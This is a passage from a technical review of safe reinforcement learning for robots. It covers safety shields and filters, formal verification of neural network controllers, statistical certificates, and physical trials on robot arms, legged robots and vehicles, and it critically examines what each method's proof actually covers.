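A robot can also learn the backup controller from its own experience. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train one policy to do the task and another to make accidents as unlikely as possible. The robot may take an action if the risk of taking it once and then following the safer policy is below a threshold. Unlike many filters, theirs also gives each rejected action a learned value of zero, which discourages the task policy from proposing it. This works if no reward is negative, since otherwise zero could be the highest value.

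The guarantee depends on where the risk estimate comes from. If the designer supplies the true probabilities, the robot is safe from the first episode. If the robot estimates the probabilities by counting what happens, the guarantee begins only after it has visited every combination of state and action about

(H/ε)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ)

times. H is the number of decisions within which a dangerous action shows its effect, ε the permitted error in the risk, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. In the wall game with H = 6, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is about 2.2 billion visits to each combination, leaving out a constant factor. At ten decisions a second, a single combination would take seven years. In the third version, the robot estimates the risk directly without a model of its motion, and the theorem promises safety only in the limit of endless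 learning.

The formula describes the worst case. In tests on grid worlds and small games, the learned versions reached the required safety probability almost everywhere, presumably with far fewer visits, and fell short mainly in larger problems. But when data are scarce, a learner may permit a dangerous action, whereas a robust shield permits too few actions.

When the probabilities are known, the method can also be compared with an earlier shield that uses a risk budget. On one grid world, Goodall and Belardinelli report a return of 26.3 for their method and 19.0 for the budget shield, with both close to the required 99% safety probability. They attribute the gap to the extra choices a policy has to learn when it divides a budget. The budget shield may therefore be worse for learning, even though it is more permissive in theory.

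For larger problems, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe replaces the counts. This version was tested on the video game Seaquest, with rules such as "after picking up a diver, surface within 30 steps". It earned more reward than comparable methods and rarely violated the rules. However, for one of the two sets of rules tested, a learner without any safety constraint also rarely violated them. The guarantees apply to this version only if the network's predictions are accurate enough.

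### Giving up the model

Some designers have neither a model nor data to build one before training. For them, *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) trains a network, called a cost critic, to estimate the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. The robot again has a budget. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1, the remaining budget is 0.01, and the critic estimates a cost of 0.04 for coasting and 0 for braking. A policy that always coasts would exceed the budget, so the shield replaces some of the coasting with braking, the safest action, until the average cost is within budget. The robot would then coast in a quarter of cases and brake in the rest.

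This no longer guarantees that the robot avoids the wall, or even that its probability of a collision stays below the limit. It bounds the expected discounted cost by

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where x₀ is the initial budget, Δ the critic's largest error for any state and action, and γ the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the second term is 2. If a collision costs 1 and ends the run, the expected cost can never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is useless. To keep the second term at 0.01, the critic would have to be accurate to 0.00005 everywhere, including in states the robot has hardly visited. Nobody can measure this error without knowing the true costs.

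The method did better than this calculation suggests when Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli tested it on six simulated tasks. In two tasks with a speed limit, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training, and in two that involved driving in a circle, it did so after a few steps. In the remaining two, where the robot had to reach a goal among hazards, the average cost was mostly below the limit, but individual training runs could exceed it. The only method that was reliably safe on these two tasks received hardly any reward.

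### When the robot sees through a camera

All these methods assume that the robot knows its state to within a small error. A camera supplies only an image, in which an object detector has to find the obstacles. The safety proof of Hunt and colleagues therefore assumes that the detector locates every relevant object to within a known error.

Small errors in position are easier to handle than missed objects, because the robot can subtract the largest possible error from each distance estimate, as with any distance sensor. Suppose a detector overlooks a wall in one image in a thousand. At ten images a second, this happens 36 times an hour. If the misses are isolated, each one affects at most one decision, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm. The designer can add that to the stopping distance. But a detector that overlooks a glass door in one image is likely to overlook it in the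 next as well, since the door looks almost the same, and no reasonable margin covers a whole series of misses. The model monitor doesn't detect them either, because the robot's motion agrees with the model until it hits the glass.

A detector can also mislabel an object it finds. Fulton and Platzer suggest treating this as a choice between candidate models, for example one in which the obstacle stands still and one in which it moves. This helps if the object's motion soon rules out a model, but a motionless object never rules out the model of a person who can walk at up to 1 m/s, because that person may also stand still. To accelerate while moving at 1 m/s, the robot therefore needs 1.06 m of free floor instead of 0.41 m in front of every pillar, just as it does for a person, unless the designer is willing to let safety depend on the detector's label.

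## Can the trained policy itself be verified?

A filter protects the robot whatever the policy proposes, but it has to run for as long as the robot does. A proof that the trained network never proposes a forbidden action would let the robot drive without the filter. The proof has to be about the finished network, because a policy trained behind a filter may be unsafe without it.

### What the proof has to show

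For the robot at the wall, the proof has to establish one implication for every distance and speed:

d ≥ v²/4 → the network's action is permitted

If this holds, the robot starts inside the invariant, and every action the network chooses keeps it there. It then doesn't matter if the network behaves badly outside the invariant, because the robot never reaches those states.

A very small network shows how such a proof works. Many control networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose the policy has a single unit:

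a = −ReLU(7 − 20d)

The robot coasts when it is at least 35 cm from the wall and brakes harder the closer it gets. From 25 cm inwards it brakes as hard as it can, at 2 m/s². Suppose also that it never drives faster than 1 m/s. The unit has two cases, and in each of them the network is a simple linear function:

- At 35 cm or more, the robot coasts. This needs 35 cm at 1 m/s and less at lower speeds, so coasting is permitted.
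- Below 35 cm, the robot brakes with some strength b. At 1 m/s, the distance to spare after one control period is 0.0025 · b · (2 − b) metres, which is never negative for b between 0 and 2. Lower speeds leave more to spare, and full braking is always permitted.

Two cases therefore cover infinitely many states, but the proof only covers a robot that starts at 1 m/s or less. Such a robot stays within that limit because the network never accelerates. At 1.4 m/s and 49 cm from the wall, a robot could still stop, but this network coasts, which needs 63 cm.

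A network with N units can have 2ᴺ cases, or about 10⁸¹ for 270 units. Network verifiers are practical only because they can rule out most of these cases without checking each one.

### Checking the network alone or together with the robot

Open-loop verification checks the network alone and proves a relation between its inputs and outputs. This is enough here because the earlier proof about the model already covers the motion.

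Closed-loop verification analyses the network and robot together. A program computes reachable sets as described earlier, but with the network choosing the action at each decision. This method needs no invariant, but including the network introduces more impossible combinations, which enlarge the sets at every step.

When a robot moving at 1 m/s is between 29 and 31 cm from the wall, the one-unit network brakes at 1.2 m/s² at the near end of this range and at 0.8 m/s² at the far end. If the program stores only the range of each quantity, it loses the connection between distance and braking. After one period, its box includes a robot 19.4 cm from the wall at 0.92 m/s, which needs 21.2 cm to stop, more than it has left. No real robot gets there, because it would have to start at the near end and brake as if it were at the far end. The policy is safe, but the program already fails to prove it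 after one decision. More complex shapes preserve part of the connection, but their errors still build up over a long run.

### From a proof about the model to a proof about the network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns the implication above into a general method. The method takes two formulas, the invariant and the ModelPlex controller monitor, from a model proved safe in KeYmaera X. It then uses a network verifier to search for a state in which the invariant holds but the network's action fails the monitor. If no such state exists, the paper's theorem guarantees that the model stays safe for unlimited time when the network replaces the original controller.

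The difficulty is that efficient network verifiers accept only linear conditions, whereas even the wall example contains v². The conditions also contain many combinations of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues deal with this in four steps:

1. They enclose each curve between straight lines. Between 0.8 and 1 m/s, for example, two parallel lines can enclose the braking distance v²/4 in a band only 2.5 mm wide.
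2. They divide the possible inputs into regions that don't overlap, so that the verifier doesn't analyse the same inputs repeatedly.
3. An existing verifier searches each region for violations of the linear conditions.
4. Around any violation it finds, the network is a linear function. A solver can therefore check against the original curve whether the violation is real or an effect of the straight lines.

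The last step makes the method complete for ReLU networks, meaning that in principle it either proves the condition or finds a real counterexample. A counterexample is an action the monitor forbids, but if the monitor is more cautious than necessary, that action may not lead to a crash.

The designer can also limit the ranges of the variables, since a network is usually reliable only where it was trained. The theorem then covers a run only while the variables stay within those ranges.

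#### Cruise control

The researchers trained two networks with PPO to follow another car, one with 128 ReLUs and one with 256. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and on how closely the lines followed the curves. The larger network was unsafe. It chose forbidden actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation.

They then retrained this network, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where the verifier had found violations. After two rounds, violations remained only at very small distances from the car in front, where an emergency-braking controller can take over. For all other states in the chosen ranges, the proof covers a trip of any length.

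Teuber and colleagues compared this with four closed-loop tools, running each on only 0.009% of the states. One tool took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and the other three reached no result. Their own analysis of the retrained network took 124 seconds.

They also tried to use the successful closed-loop tool to show that the car never leaves the invariant. The tool couldn't represent the invariant's curved edge, so they had to leave out states close to it, where a wrong action is most dangerous. With one choice of settings, the tool "verified" even the original network, which they knew to be unsafe.

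#### Aircraft and an airship

A harder test used networks that other researchers had built for an aircraft collision avoidance system. The networks, which have 270 ReLUs each, advise a pilot to climb or descend. Teuber and colleagues checked them for eight possible previous advisories, with the other aircraft in level flight. For two of these, "do not climb" and "do not descend", they proved the new advice safe in about 20 minutes each. For each of the other six, they found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with counterexamples, usually in four to five and a half hours. In one counterexample, the network first advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

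Both proofs assume level flight. When the researchers let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two advisories as well. They also left out the advisory "clear of conflict", as earlier work had.

A simulated airship that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind shows most clearly what a proof adds to testing. After 1.4 million training steps, the policy flew 30,000 steps without a crash. In a 4.1-hour analysis, the verifier still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The policy failed only under particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred because the simulator drew each gust at random.

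#### When nobody knows an invariant

The method needs an invariant and a monitor from an existing proof. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes an alternative, which is to train a second network as a certificate that plays the role of the barrier function h. After each round of training, the verifier Marabou searches for states that violate the certificate's conditions. The researchers add points near each counterexample to the training data and retrain both networks. When Marabou finds no more counterexamples, both the controller and its certificate are verified. This process is not guaranteed to finish, and Marabou has to analyse two networks instead of one.

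### Verifying a simpler policy during training

Checking a network once after training may take minutes, but training changes the network thousands of times, and each change would require a new check. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma et al., 2020) reports that the best tools of the time could not verify any of the networks in its tests within half an hour. The paper's algorithm, REVEL, therefore verifies a simpler policy that accompanies the network. This policy is a short program that divides the states into regions and computes the action in each region with a linear formula.

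The designer supplies a first program that is safe but may perform poorly. REVEL then repeats three steps:

1. It trains a network to imitate the program.
2. It improves the network by policy gradient. Before each action, a monitor checks whether every possible next state lies in the program's invariant. If not, the program acts instead.
3. It fits a new program to the improved policy, allowing only programs that it can prove safe, and computes a new invariant.

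For the robot at the wall, the first program might brake at only 1 m/s². The robot would then need 50 cm to stop from 1 m/s, so the monitor would let it coast only when it is at least 60 cm from the wall. If the network learns to brake harder and the next program copies it, braking at 2 m/s², the monitor permits coasting at distances down to 35 cm. This shield can therefore become less restrictive as the policy improves, unlike an ordinary shield, which stays the same throughout training.

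The proof covers the program, both on its own and combined with the network. The network alone may still be unsafe, so the robot has to keep running the monitor and the program after training.

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated tasks, including cruise control and driving around obstacles. Two learners without a verified shield violated the safety property in eight tasks each, in some cases thousands of times per run. REVEL outperformed a version with a fixed shield on four tasks, and it roughly matched or outperformed an ordinary learner on seven. On eight of the ten tasks, building shields took an average of 87% of REVEL's computing time. In the slowest case this took almost eight hours, compared with 72 minutes for training the network. The designers had to write a piecewise linear model of each task by hand, and the safety properties covered only a limited time.

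One reason not to train the simple program directly is that reinforcement learning may fail to find a safe one. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which presents an earlier method for deriving a program from a finished network, reports such failures even where a single linear formula would have been enough.

### Verifying against a learned model

REVEL needs a model before training starts. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, present an algorithm called VELM that learns one. In each round, it does the following:

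1. The robot collects data, with a shield in every round but the first.
2. A program searches for short formulas that predict the next state, using sums, products, sines and cosines. It adds an error band wide enough to include every observation so far.
3. The learner improves the network in this learned model.
4. A program fits a series of linear controllers to the network, one for each moment of the task, and adjusts them until a reachability tool can prove them safe.
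5. The states those controllers can reach become the safe region for the next round. If the network's action might lead outside it, the linear controller acts instead.

Using a separate controller for each decision allows each controller to be very simple. For a robot that starts between 0.99 and 1.01 m from the wall at 1 m/s, the whole series can be "coast for the first seven decisions, then brake." The robot starts braking between 29 and 31 cm from the wall, which is safe. A reachability tool can analyze these controllers much more easily than a network, so its errors stay small enough for the proof to cover the whole task. But the schedule doesn't work for a robot that starts 60 cm from the wall, and the proof doesn't cover anything after the task ends.

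The object of the proof is again the simpler controller, this time in the learned model. If the real next state falls outside the predicted range with a probability of less than δ per decision, the shielded robot is safe after t decisions with a probability of at least

(1 − δ)ᵗ

For δ = 0.1% and 200 decisions, this is only 82%. The designer also doesn't know δ exactly, because the error band comes from data that may not include rare events.

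Nearly all of the robot's violations of the safety property across ten simulated tasks came in the first round, when it had no shield. Wang and Zhu report 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than with SPICE, an earlier method that looks only a few steps ahead. Building the shields took about 28% of the computing time and learning the model took 9%. On most tasks, REVEL spent a much larger share of its time on shields. The reward was usually close to that of an unrestricted learner. The exception was a seven-variable model of a molecular network that starts close to unsafe states, where the shield replaced 49% of the actions.

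### Giving the network fewer states to distinguish

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) changes the network's input to make verification easier. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the box instead of the exact state. The network then chooses one action for the whole box, so a model checker can treat the trained policy as a finite system. If a property fails, the model checker returns the boxes involved. The algorithm divides these into smaller boxes and continues training until it has verified every property.

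Suppose one box contains all states between 30 and 40 cm from the wall at speeds between 0.8 and 1 m/s, and the network coasts there. The check fails because a robot at 30 cm and 1 m/s has to brake. If the algorithm splits the box at 35 cm, the network can learn to brake in the nearer half and keep coasting in the farther half.

Here the proof covers the trained policy itself, as long as the robot keeps converting its measurements into boxes. The proof can cover safety and other properties, such as whether the robot eventually reaches the plate. Jin and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. On six classic control tasks, they report that their policies were easier to verify and more reliable than conventionally trained ones, and earned competitive rewards.

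The number of boxes limits this approach. With ten intervals per variable, two variables give 100 boxes and ten variables give ten billion. Splitting only the boxes that cause problems helps, but a safe region with a complicated edge still needs many small ones. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes another training loop that uses a verifier. This loop needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks, but it took longer overall than ordinary training because of the verification.

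### Policies that choose at random

Many learning algorithms train a policy that assigns a probability to each action and then samples one. Anderson and colleagues count such a policy as safe only if every action with a nonzero probability is safe. A softmax policy without a mask gives every action a nonzero probability, so it fails this test in any state where some action is unsafe. A designer can instead verify the version of the policy that always takes the most likely action.

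Another option is to prove an upper limit on the probability of an accident. For each box of states, a verifier computes the highest and lowest probability the network could give to each action. A probabilistic model checker then assumes the most dangerous values within these limits, as it does for a robust shield. For example, suppose a policy has a 1.8% chance of coasting when the robot is 30 cm from the wall and moving at 1 m/s. Across the box from 29 to 31 cm, that chance varies between 1.2% and 2.7%. If the robot faces only one dangerous decision per run, the proof limits the risk of an accident to 2.7%. Smaller boxes would bring the limit closer to the true value.

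When there are too many boxes, a program can estimate the risk by simulation. One way to do this is deep statistical model checking, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) attributes to Gros and colleagues. The network chooses the actions in an MDP, and a program checks the property on many random runs. The network can be any size because the program only needs its outputs.

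### Statistical guarantees

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses the same idea to train policies as well as test them. Its algorithm makes small random changes to the network's weights, measures the reward and violations over whole runs, and moves the weights in the direction that worked better. It then tests the policy on random scenarios, each with its own starting state and disturbances. Any scenario in which the policy violates a requirement is added to the next round of training, and the loop ends when a test finds no violation.

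The result is a certificate with two numbers. With confidence of at least 1 − δ, the probability of a scenario that violates the requirements is at most ε. In the simplest test of this kind, the policy has to complete N random runs without a violation, where N is large enough that

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ

With δ = 5%, this takes 299 runs for ε = 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1% and about three million for one in a million. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, although each run takes longer to simulate for a complicated robot.

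This independence from size is the method's main advantage. Curcio and colleagues applied it to Humanoid, a simulated two-legged walking task that is among the hardest in its collection, and certified a reward of at least 12,240, one of the highest published values. They also tested published policies from conventional algorithms against safety requirements implied by those policies' own rewards, and most didn't qualify for any guarantee.

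They write that their policy guarantees the figure never falls, from any starting state. The certificate they define is weaker, because it allows a fall with probability ε. With ε = 0.1%, the figure could still fall ten times in 10,000 runs on average.

A certificate of this kind also applies only to the distribution of test scenarios. The airship policy flew 30,000 steps in randomly drawn wind without a crash, so it could probably have received a statistical certificate for that wind distribution. The exact analysis found the dangerous gust sequences because it covered every sequence the model allows.

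*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) applies the same training and testing procedure to small robot controllers and certifies each policy together with the region in which it may operate. The certificate again covers runs of a fixed length. The paper gives another reason to judge whole runs, which is that successive states are almost identical at very high control rates, making ordinary reinforcement learning difficult.

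### How far each proof reaches

| Method | What is shown to be safe | In which model | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teuber and colleagues | The network | Equations written by hand | Unlimited time |
| REVEL | The network with its monitor and program | Piecewise linear model written by hand | Limited time in the tests |
| VELM | The network with its shield | Formulas learned from data | One task, with a probability |
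| Trainify | The network reading boxes | Known equations without randomness | Unlimited time |
| SMC-ES | The network, statistically | A simulator | One run of fixed length |

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified by 2024 were the aircraft networks, with 270 ReLUs. The related methods they knew of that cover unlimited time had reached only about 30 units in similar settings. Networks for simulated robots commonly have two layers of 256 units, or 512 in total. The number of inputs is an even tighter limit, because the time needed to check counterexamples exactly grows doubly exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case. A walking robot has dozens of inputs, compared with two for cruise control (distance and relative speed).

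Work from 2026 extends verification to larger policies mainly by weakening the guarantee. Curcio and colleagues still see no rigorous solution for deploying learned policies on complex systems, and say that exact methods often can't handle continuous tasks with many variables. Similarly, Manganaris and colleagues say in their survey that the complexity that makes modern robot policies capable also makes them hard to trust.

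### Proving the policy or keeping the filter

The filter for the robot at the wall evaluates one line of arithmetic ten times a second. A proof about a cruise-control network takes a minute or more to compute, but then requires no computation while the car drives. Computing time alone is therefore rarely a reason to prefer the proof, unless the filter is much more complicated than a formula.

Most of the human work is the same whether the monitor checks single actions or the whole network, because someone has to write the model, find the invariant and derive the monitor. A proof about the network has to be repeated whenever the weights change, although Teuber and colleagues can reuse the formulas. A filter that checks single actions remains valid for any new network, so it suits a robot that continues to learn after deployment.

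The proof has an advantage when many robots use the same fixed policy, or when a filter's interventions would themselves cause problems. Attempting the proof also shows where the policy fails, and the designer can use those failures to retrain the policy, as in the cruise-control example. If a few small regions remain unsafe, the robot needs a fallback only there.

But a robot with a verified policy still needs measurements. The network in the wall example uses the same distance and speed readings as the filter would, so a wrong reading can invalidate both the network's guarantee and the filter's. A policy that climbs stairs without seeing them doesn't receive the distance to the next step as an input, so an implication about that distance can't be checked from the network alone. A wet floor also invalidates both the network's and the filter's guarantees. The robot therefore still needs a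 model monitor, and a fallback controller for when the monitor reports a mismatch.

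## How much has been shown on physical robots?

Apart from CBF-RL's humanoid trials, every experiment described so far took place in a simulator. A trial on a physical robot tests all the assumptions of a safety proof together, including the strength of the brakes and the speed of the computer. But these trials are slow, and the studies below report a few dozen runs at most. A robot that completes 25 runs without a collision could still have a true collision rate of 11%, so trials on this scale can't replace a proof, and it matters what each study proved.

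The strongest proofs cover the controller that runs on the robot, assuming its errors stay within known limits. Others cover only a simplified model, such as one that treats a walking robot as a point on the floor. In other studies, the filter relies on a neural network's estimate of what is safe, and nobody has proved anything about the network itself.

### An arm that may touch people

The most complete proof here comes from work on robot arms. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes SARA shield, a filter for an arm that shares a table with a person. It works much like the stopping-distance test for the wall. In each 6 ms control period, the shield plans one short step towards the goal followed by a full stop. It then computes everywhere the arm and each part of the person's body could be before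 the arm stops, assuming the person moves at up to 1.6 m/s. If the plan passes, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the stop from the last plan that passed.

The earlier shield that Thumm and Althoff built for reinforcement learning in 2022 stopped the arm before any contact was possible. The new version permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is too low to injure the person. The limit depends on whether the body part can move away. For a hand hit by a sharp-edged tool, it is 0.375 J if the hand is free and 0.02 J if the arm could clamp it. In one test, the arm's effective mass at the contact point was 4.26 kg, so these limits correspond to speeds of 0.42 m/s and 0.10 m/s.

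The shield must therefore check whether the arm could trap a hand against the table or between two of its own links. It can rule this out if the gap stays wider than the hand, or if every point on the link is moving away from the table. Otherwise, it applies the stricter limit.

The researchers tested a Schunk LWA 4P arm on a device that imitates the stiffness of human body parts. They took five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 force readings exceeded its limit. The arm also struck pendulums of different weights and never transferred more energy to them than the limit allowed. No person took part in these collisions. In the force tests, the researchers entered the position of the simulated body part manually.

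In the performance test, a person stacked blocks, drove screws and did similar tasks beside the moving arm. The arm covered 94% of the path it would have covered without a shield, compared with 56% under the older method that avoids all contact. Simulations with the recorded movements of six people gave similar figures. In these simulations, the arm covered only 7% under a simple rule that stops it whenever someone is within 1.17 m of its base.

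The arm followed a scripted path in these tests, so they involved no learned policy. Because the shield checks only the planned motion, it should protect people from a learned policy just as well, but the tests don't show how well such a policy would perform its task with the shield in place. The proof holds only if the motion-tracking system measures the person's position to within a known error, the person doesn't lunge into the arm, and the arm follows its planned path to within a known error. Thumm and colleagues assume this last limit for their controller and cite other work that shows how to establish one. Their proof limits the force in the first half second of a contact, so they added a force sensor that reacts within 0.1 s to stop the arm from continuing to squeeze.

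### Arms among fixed obstacles

In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) filtered the output of a learned policy, but the policy had learned by imitating 100 human demonstrations, and the filter ran only after training. The guarantee covers only obstacles that stay still while the arm moves, so it doesn't extend to people.

Before each action, the filter samples 1,024 arm positions from a region around the current one and checks them for collisions in a simulated copy of the scene. It removes the parts of the region where collisions occur and samples again, until a statistical test passes. It then shrinks the proposed action to fit the remaining region, using the ray mask described earlier with the arm's current position as the centre. If the test hasn't passed after 12 rounds, a fallback controller moves the arm towards the middle of the region.

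The intended guarantee is that, with 99.5% confidence, at most 2% of the region's volume leads to a collision. This is a statement about the region, and a policy that always heads for the same corner could hit the bad 2% more often. Beaudin and colleagues assume that the policy's actions are spread evenly over the region. There is also a question about the number of samples. Their theorem requires at least

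2 · log(1/δ) / (ετ²)

samples, where δ is 0.005, ε is 0.02 and τ, a setting of the statistical test, is 0.5. With the natural logarithm, which such bounds normally use, this comes to about 2,100, roughly twice the number they list. The collision counts are therefore better evidence than the stated confidence.

In one experiment, a UFactory xArm7 robot arm had to pick up an object and drop it into a bin. The task included an obstacle that was absent from the policy's training.

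| Setting, 25 runs each | Task completed | Runs with a collision | Time per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no filter | 64% | not applicable | 49 s |
| Obstacle, no filter | 52% | 100% | 54 s |
| Obstacle and filter | 44% | 0% | 97 s |

The filter prevented every collision, while completed tasks fell from 52% to 44%, a difference of two runs. The larger drawback was the extra time. In successful runs the filter changed 71% of the actions, and in failed runs the fallback controller kept pushing the arm away from the obstacle while the policy kept pushing it back. Beaudin and colleagues suggest training the policy with the filter to reduce such conflicts. In 20 further runs, a camera located the obstacle, the filter treated it as 2 mm larger than measured, and the arm again had no collisions.

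A proof about a simplified model still needs testing, as a simulated comparison with a different arm shows. RAIL, an earlier filter, has a guarantee based on a simplified model of the arm. Over 200 simulated episodes, the arm still collided in 0.8% of time steps with RAIL, compared with 0.04% with X-Safe and 31% without a filter. A difference between the simplified arm and the simulated one would have this effect, but the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

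Larger policies, which take camera images and written instructions as input, are further from any guarantee. *CarryOn* (2026) reports that a policy trained on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations still violated the safety rules in 52.6% of episodes in simulated tabletop tasks. With another policy, replacing an earlier filter with one based on geometric checks reduced violations from 42.0% to 17.2%, but the robot completed its task without a violation in only 14.8% of episodes.

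### Legged robots

Researchers have mostly used learned filters for legged robots because a robot that freezes in the middle of a step may fall over, whereas an arm can stop and stay where it is.

In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues had a four-legged Unitree Go2 play a touchdown game against a person. The attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out, and the defender tries to prevent this. The robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter in simulation against an opponent whose only aim was to make the robot fail. They then trained the game policy with this filter on and kept it on for the physical matches. The rival policies had no filter.

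| Method, 10 matches per role | Reached the line | Safe when attacking | Held the line | Safe when defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in training and play | 70% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 50% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Fixed penalty | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Adaptive penalty | 20% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The perfect score in the last row comes from a robot that moved passively across the field and never challenged the attacker. The filtered robot did best overall, but it broke a rule in 3 of 20 matches, compared with 6 of 20 for the next best method. With so few matches, this difference could easily be chance, and the filtered robot's true violation rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. However, the person reached higher average peak speeds against the filtered robot, so that robot's matches may have been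 harder.

Wu and colleagues also prove a theorem that extends Oh and colleagues' result on filtered learning to two players. The theorem assumes that both players have perfect filters, meaning filters that keep them safe whatever the opponent does. If neither player can then gain by changing policy in the filtered game, neither could gain by switching to any other safe policy in the original game. A perfect filter would also have prevented all three violations, so the trained filter was not perfect on the physical robot, whether because of errors in the network or differences between the simulator and the field.

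The rival policies played the physical matches without a filter, so those results don't show whether the benefit came from having a filter or from training with it. The researchers separated the two in simulation by adding the filter to rival policies after training. For the policy whose training episodes had ended at each violation, the win rate in the attack-and-defence game fell from 68% to 46%, while the share of safe matches stayed at about 70%. Most of the other policies became safer with the filter, but none came close to the win rate of the policy trained with it.

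Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, apply a learned filter to a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints that has to stay clear of a person. Here h(s) measures how far any part of the robot reaches into the protected area, with a negative value outside it. A network called a safety critic estimates the largest h that will occur if the robot takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible:

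Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min Q(s′, a′)}

where s′ is the next state and the minimum runs over the next actions a′. An action with a positive value leads to a violation that the robot can no longer avoid. A second network, the filter, learns to turn a proposed action a into a corrected action b that makes

|b − a|² + λ · max(Q(s, b) + δ, 0)

as small as possible. The first term keeps b close to the proposal. The second penalizes unsafe actions, with a weight λ and a safety margin δ. This approximates projection, but it also gives an answer when no safe action exists, namely the action with the least predicted harm. If someone pushes the robot hard towards a person, it can give up its balance and fall the other way.

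In 4,096 simulated walks, the humanoid entered the protected area twice with the filter and about 800 times without it. With the filter, it kept 97% of the reward. When the simulation began with a push, the humanoid stayed out of the area in 85.5% of runs with the filter and 21.5% without it. With a simpler filter based on a control barrier function, it stayed out in 84.5% of runs, close enough to 85.5% that the difference could be chance.

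On the physical G1, the researchers used boxes in place of a person. After a light push the robot regained its balance, and after a strong one it fell away from the boxes onto its legs and torso. The researchers call these demonstrations qualitative and give no failure rates. The robot scanned its surroundings ten times a second but made 50 decisions a second, so up to five decisions in a row relied on the same scan. A person walking at 1 m/s moves 10 cm between scans, and the researchers didn't measure how such delays affect safety.

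The filter ran during both training and deployment, as the theorem on filtered learning requires, and Zhang and colleagues restate that theorem as a lemma for their method. They add that the lemma doesn't guarantee the deployed controller is safe, because their learned filter only approximates the perfect one. One of their tests, on a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration, shows how much this approximation can matter. The correct answer is known for this system, which is much like the robot at the wall. With the chosen λ, every run that could be safe was safe, and the return was within 1% of the best possible. With a quarter of that λ, almost every run was unsafe. A designer has to find a suitable λ by testing, and the humanoid has no known answer to compare with.

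### Wheeled vehicles and drones

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) tests a drifting car only in simulation, using MATLAB and CarSim. It lists tests on F1Tenth, a platform for small physical race cars, as future work. A learned policy chooses how sharply the car should turn and estimates the road's grip. During and after training, a filter changes the turn as little as possible to keep the predicted path within 1.5 m of the track's centre for the next ten steps.

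The filter reduced the car's average distance from the intended path by 26%, but it did not keep the car within its limits. Early in training, episodes still ended because the car strayed 5 m from the path. The filter's model predicts only the distance from the path and the error in heading, and treats speed, sideways slip and turning rate as constant during the prediction. The filter also doesn't require the tenth predicted step to end in a state from which the car can continue safely, so it can permit an action that leaves no safe choice later. Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers could save time by omitting the filter after enough training, but the results when other researchers removed a filter after training are evidence against this.

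Zhou and colleagues cite two studies on drones. Bejarano and colleagues almost eliminated violations by combining a filter with reward penalties and safe resets, so it is hard to say how much the filter contributed. Wabersich and colleagues developed a predictive filter with a safety guarantee, but demonstrated it on a quadrotor only in numerical simulation.

### Why robots with many joints get weaker guarantees

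The table ranks the studies by how far their proofs reach.

| Study | What the proof covers | Filter active | Physical tests with the filter | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumm and colleagues | Arm and person, within assumed error limits | During a scripted task | 100 force readings, pendulum tests, shared tasks | None in the force and pendulum tests |
| Beaudin and colleagues | Share of nearby arm positions that collide with fixed obstacles | After training | 45 runs | None |
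| Wu and colleagues | A perfect filter, not the learned one | During and after training | 20 matches | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A perfect filter, not the learned one | During and after training | Demonstrations | No figures |
| Zhou and colleagues | No safety proof | During and after training | None | Simulation only |

CBF-RL would rank below the two arm studies because its proof applies only while the filter is on and the controller sets the body's velocity directly. The two studies with the best proofs didn't use reinforcement learning, and the filters on the physical robots that did use it had no proof.

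One reason is that the filter on the Go2 reads 62 numbers and controls 12 joints, while exact methods can handle only about six quantities.

Another reason is that a walking robot moves by pushing against the ground, and its equations of motion change whenever a foot lands or slips. An arm can hold still in almost any position, so a proof about it is mostly geometry. Nobody has a simple formula for the states from which a walking robot can avoid both a fall and a collision, but a network can learn an estimate from millions of simulated steps.

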